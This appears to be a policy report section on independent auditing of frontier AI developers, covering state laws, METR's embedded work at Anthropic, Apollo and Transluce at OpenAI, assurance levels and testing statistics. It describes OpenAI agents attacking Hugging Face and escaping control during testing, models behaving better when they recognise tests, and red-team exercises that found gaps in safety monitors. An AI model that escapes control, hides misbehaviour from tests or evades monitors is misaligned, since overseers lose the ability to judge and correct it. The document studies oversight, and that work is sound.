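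A developer also can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI on 16 November, notes that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. Those events didn't necessarily meet SB 53's definition, and outsiders can't judge whether they did because OpenAI has not described them all.

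The attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened an investigation in September and then served a subpoena. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) reported the subpoena on 2 October. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. An OpenAI spokesperson told Barmann (*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026) that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had identified.

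The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. Its title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, although the allegations seem to fit SB 53. Unfair competition law can treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful practice, so SB 53 may still be relevant. Under these older laws, Bonta doesn't have to prove that the attack was a critical safety incident. No court has ruled on the allegations.

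OpenAI and some California officials say they want a stronger law. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). By early December, Attorney General Bonta and a state senator were putting forward a bill to slow AI development and manage its risks, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

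### How far the comparison with hiring goes

A New York employer decides whether a score "substantially" assists its managers, and OpenAI decided whether its framework's safeguards applied to GPT-5.3-Codex. In both cases the company interprets the condition that triggers its duty, using facts that outsiders can't see. OpenAI also wrote the condition itself, while New York employers at least have to use a definition and a formula that the city wrote.

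New York City has thousands of employers and no list of those that use hiring software, whereas California could easily contact every large frontier developer. It could ask each one for a yearly log of the incidents it considered reporting but decided not to, with a sentence explaining each decision. Officials could then see how companies interpret the definition of a reportable incident, and compare the logs with anything victims or employees later disclose. SB 53 doesn't require such a log, though *Trust but Verify* concludes that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

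Cost is a weaker objection to frontier AI laws than it was in Colorado, where businesses with modest budgets faced yearly assessments. A company that trains frontier models and has over $500 million in revenue can afford to keep dated records of its safety decisions and pay people to examine them.

In one respect, though, frontier developers are harder to check than employers. A hiring tool produces thousands of results, so an auditor with good data can count who advanced. A safety framework is supposed to prevent disasters that may never have happened before. A year without a disaster is weak evidence that the safeguards worked, because there might have been none without them either. An auditor therefore has to judge the tests and safeguards directly, which requires access to the company.

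## Outside assessors of frontier AI developers

An auditor needs a frontier developer's internal records to judge whether the company has kept its safety promises. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires developers to show those records to an independent auditor. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. Until then, outside checking depends on what the developers allow. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let a few research organisations work inside their offices.

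### Two state laws and a draft federal bill

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says it goes significantly further than California's and New York's laws because it requires developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance. The duty applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates had also pushed for audits in California and New York, but that neither state's final law included the requirement.

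Illinois auditors will still have to judge large developers largely against standards the developers wrote. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that these developers must publish and implement a safety framework. An auditor can check whether a company ran a test it promised, but vague promises will be as hard to judge as the EU's broad duties for platforms.

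California has started with the auditors instead. Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813, now Chapter 179 of the 2026 statutes, on 9 September 2026, according to the bill tracker GovBuddy. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes it as a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems and models. The state's Government Operations Agency must certify these organisations by 1 January 2028, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article republished by McNerney's office. CIO Dive reported that Newsom also signed a bill creating a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity.

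The final version of SB 813 is more modest than earlier ones. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed a version that would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for meeting the law and one for going well beyond it. An older version might have protected developers from liability in lawsuits over certified models, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. Such protection would have given companies a reason to seek certification, but also to look for a lenient certifier.

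Illinois's audits begin on the same day as California's certification deadline, so the first auditors in Illinois may not be certified by any state. A federal law could change these plans. In October 2026 Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would not require evaluators to have a licence. The Next Web reported that the bill would also override some state laws, and that Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

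### METR's staff at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". Six METR employees got company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture.

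Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. Under older terms, the company could have blocked all of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed one of its safety arguments for METR. Anthropic made no redactions, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal report and none of the records behind it.

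METR published the first results of its deeper access on 5 November. It had examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If a company's models improve much faster, it has less time to notice and fix problems. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, and drew on about fifteen staff interviews and internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use AI models free of charge for the analysis. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

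Readers cannot check the main conclusions about risk in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says it could share those conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose the redactions and listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. With New York's bias audits, by contrast, anyone can redo the arithmetic, but outsiders cannot tell whether the applicants in the data were real.

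The access produced findings that no reader of public documents could have made. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in its private risk report, where its central estimate was just below a factor of two and it called a higher factor than two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

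METR also disagreed with Anthropic about a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had seen the evidence and could disagree publicly, whereas when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework over GPT-5.3-Codex, only OpenAI had the evidence to judge whether the model met the disputed condition.

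Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges also cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR might have to withdraw from the work by the standards of financial auditing.

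METR's November reviews are evidence that these ties don't stop it from criticising Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) had also published a finding that part of an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR expected the company to revise the public version. But the objection about authority still holds, because Anthropic could decline to invite METR back after a critical report, while a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

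### Four assessors at OpenAI

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get similar access at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the tasks that OpenAI has agreed with each organisation:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
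- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. A test of the company's monitoring is also planned.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to an audit, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

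Apollo Research and Transluce have published their terms in some detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work from early December and states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
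|---|---|---|---|
| What can it see? | "Employee-like" access to internal information | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |
| What can the company remove? | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
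| What else limits publication? | No company veto | Staff remarks need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | No results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Can it disclose the limits? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The rule on staff remarks could matter a great deal. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo's team that her group switched off a safety monitor for a week. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way, for example from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule is fair in that one engineer may be mistaken, but OpenAI decides which logs Apollo sees, so it has some control over both ways of establishing the claim.

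Employees and outside assessors may find it hard to talk to each other. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that embedded assessments have no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

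The most important restriction on Transluce is that it can publish results only about models that OpenAI has released, though it will have access to at least one unreleased model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on experimental models, so a similar problem could be missing from the public report even if Transluce found it. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Complaints about access and redactions go first to OpenAI's managers and can then go to that committee.

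OpenAI approves individual Transluce staff and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is standard practice for security flaws, because attackers could exploit a flaw published before the company fixes it. It is harder to justify when assessors find that OpenAI's tests were too weak to support a release, since customers might want to know that before they use the model.

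### Four levels of assurance

Readers could easily give "independently assessed" more weight than these arrangements justify. To make the differences visible, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* in January 2026. Each higher level requires the auditor to take less on trust:

- Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems. The auditor can conclude that the company's claims fit the evidence the auditor received.
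- Level 2 adds more non-public information and looks at the company as a whole. The auditor can conclude that the claims also fit the company's wider practices.
- Level 3 is for situations in which the auditor can't simply assume good faith. A favourable conclusion should mean that serious deception is unlikely.
- Level 4 consists of continuous verification designed to withstand deception. The conclusion should hold even if the company was trying to mislead the auditor.

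A company might claim that it monitored all internal use of a new model. At Level 1 it might give the auditor logs for March that show the monitor running. At Level 2 the auditor might choose the month and interview the engineers on duty. At Level 4 the auditor would need a continuous record that the company couldn't alter without detection.

METR's work at Anthropic looks closest to Level 2, and Transluce's six weeks with selected tests seem closer to Level 1. Brundage and colleagues consider Level 1 a sensible baseline and Level 2 a near-term goal for the leading developers, while the highest levels still need technical development. The scale would help readers most if every assessor had to state a level on the front page of its report, along with any claims it could not check.

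### How much testing is enough

The levels describe how closely an auditor looks but don't set a required result. No agreed standard specifies how many tests a frontier model needs, how hard the testers should try or what failure rate is acceptable.

Suppose an auditor makes 300 attempts to get a model to help with a cyberattack, and the model refuses every time. If the model actually helped 1% of the time, the chance of seeing 300 refusals in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the auditor can be roughly 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. But if people make a million such attempts, a rate just under 1% still allows almost 10,000 to succeed. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the auditor would need about three million refusals in a row.

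Even that calculation holds only if the auditor's attempts resemble those of real attackers, who keep changing their methods and share the ones that work. Two competent auditors could therefore test the same model with different amounts of effort and reach opposite conclusions without either breaking a rule. A frontier developer could avoid this problem by fixing the number of attempts and the maximum success rate in advance, much as Meta's settlement set numerical targets, and by stating the skills and time the testers would have.

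### When a model recognises a test

Models increasingly show signs of recognising when they are being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results won't show how it behaves in ordinary use. Apollo Research says its earlier work with OpenAI demonstrated that awareness of testing and oversight affects how models behave.

More tests of the same kind won't correct the error that arises when a model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves perfectly in those. An auditor who runs 10,000 tests will see about ten failures, a rate of 0.1%. Running 100,000 tests would produce about 100 failures, so the estimate would be more precise but still only a tenth of the true rate.

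Auditors with enough access can rely less on staged tests by reading records of how staff used the model, as Apollo Research plans to do at OpenAI. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model would have missed the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, because those problems arose much earlier in development.

Outside assessors can also test the safeguards by having people play the part of the misbehaving model. METR lists two such exercises in 2026, each lasting three weeks, one on Anthropic's internal monitoring and one on OpenAI's. Both found new vulnerabilities. A monitor that catches bad behaviour is useful even if nobody can predict how often the model will misbehave, though these exercises don't show that a monitor would catch everything.

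### Licences, payment, inspection and publication

No public body licenses bias auditors in New York, and one auditor there used a random-number function to generate applicants' scores. Licensing would probably have prevented some of the worst work there, because an auditor who could lose a licence would have had more reason to use proper data. In Raji and colleagues' survey, every American audit scheme that let companies choose and pay a third-party auditor also required accreditation. Anthropic's draft bill would have let developers choose and pay their auditors without requiring accreditation.

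But a licence doesn't give assessors a standard to audit against. Large accounting firms, whose profession is strictly licensed, were among the EU's platform auditors, and they still declined to interpret vague duties. A licence designed too early could also favour such firms over small research groups that know more about AI. California's certification scheme will be more useful if it tests whether applicants can find faults planted in a model or a set of records, instead of mainly checking their qualifications.

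The trial with environmental auditors is good evidence for paying assessors through a third party, since the auditors reported more accurately when a common pool paid them. Frontier AI assessment already partly resembles this, because METR and Transluce take no fee from the companies they have joined. METR says it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. However, the companies still supply the computing. According to the article on McNerney's site, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits and a model from the same family as those involved. To make assessors independent, a common fund would need to pay for computing as well as salaries.

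Fees are a greater concern in Illinois, because developers there will hire their own auditors. Developers may also be able to replace a critical auditor, as X did. Illinois could make that harder by requiring the attorney general to approve the choice of auditor, as the Justice Department had to approve Meta's appointment of Guidehouse.

Someone also has to inspect the auditors. Financial auditors that the American oversight board could inspect did better work than those it couldn't, and New York's Comptroller found at least 17 potential violations where the city's regulator had found one. Inspection is even more important when a company can redact the evidence, because the public may not be able to see why METR reached a conclusion. An inspector with access to the unredacted report could check a sample of METR's work.

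The right to publish prevents companies from hiding unfavorable audits. New York employers could commission a bias audit and keep it private if they disliked the result, and outsiders would never know it existed. Apollo and Transluce announced the subject and approximate length of their work before they had results, so if no report appears in 2027, outsiders will know that one is missing. Illinois could get the same benefit by requiring each developer to announce its auditor and the date of the next report.

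### Security, secrets and the supply of auditors

Developers have good reason to be careful about whom they let in, because an intruder who steals an assessor's files might learn how to evade a company's safeguards. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen an access key for public models in March, and in May had probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR found no sign that they had obtained sensitive information, but treated both incidents as near misses. In an earlier post, METR (2026) said it sorts what companies share into six levels of confidentiality.

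These risks are a reason for strict rules about where assessors work and what they can copy, but not for keeping assessors away from the records. Both companies already have assessors work on site with company equipment, so sensitive material need not leave the building.

Trade secrets are a stronger reason to redact a public report, since details of how a company trains its models could help competitors build dangerous systems sooner. But a regulator could still read the redacted parts, as European authorities already can when a credit agency claims a trade secret. OpenAI has partly accepted this principle by letting its foundation's safety committee read Transluce's full findings. A state official would be more independent than that committee, which is part of OpenAI's own governance.

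The most practical objection to outside audits is the shortage of auditors. Tech Jacks Solutions reported that CCIA, a technology trade group, argued that Illinois's audits have no standard method, no class of qualified auditors and no agreed rules of evidence. All three complaints were largely true in 2026. But the number of people needed may be manageable. METR's study of one question at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks. If a full yearly audit covered ten questions of that size, it would occupy five or six people for a year, and auditing ten developers would take around 60 people. Accounting firms employ far larger teams, but few people have the skills for this work, and the companies under audit are trying to hire them too.
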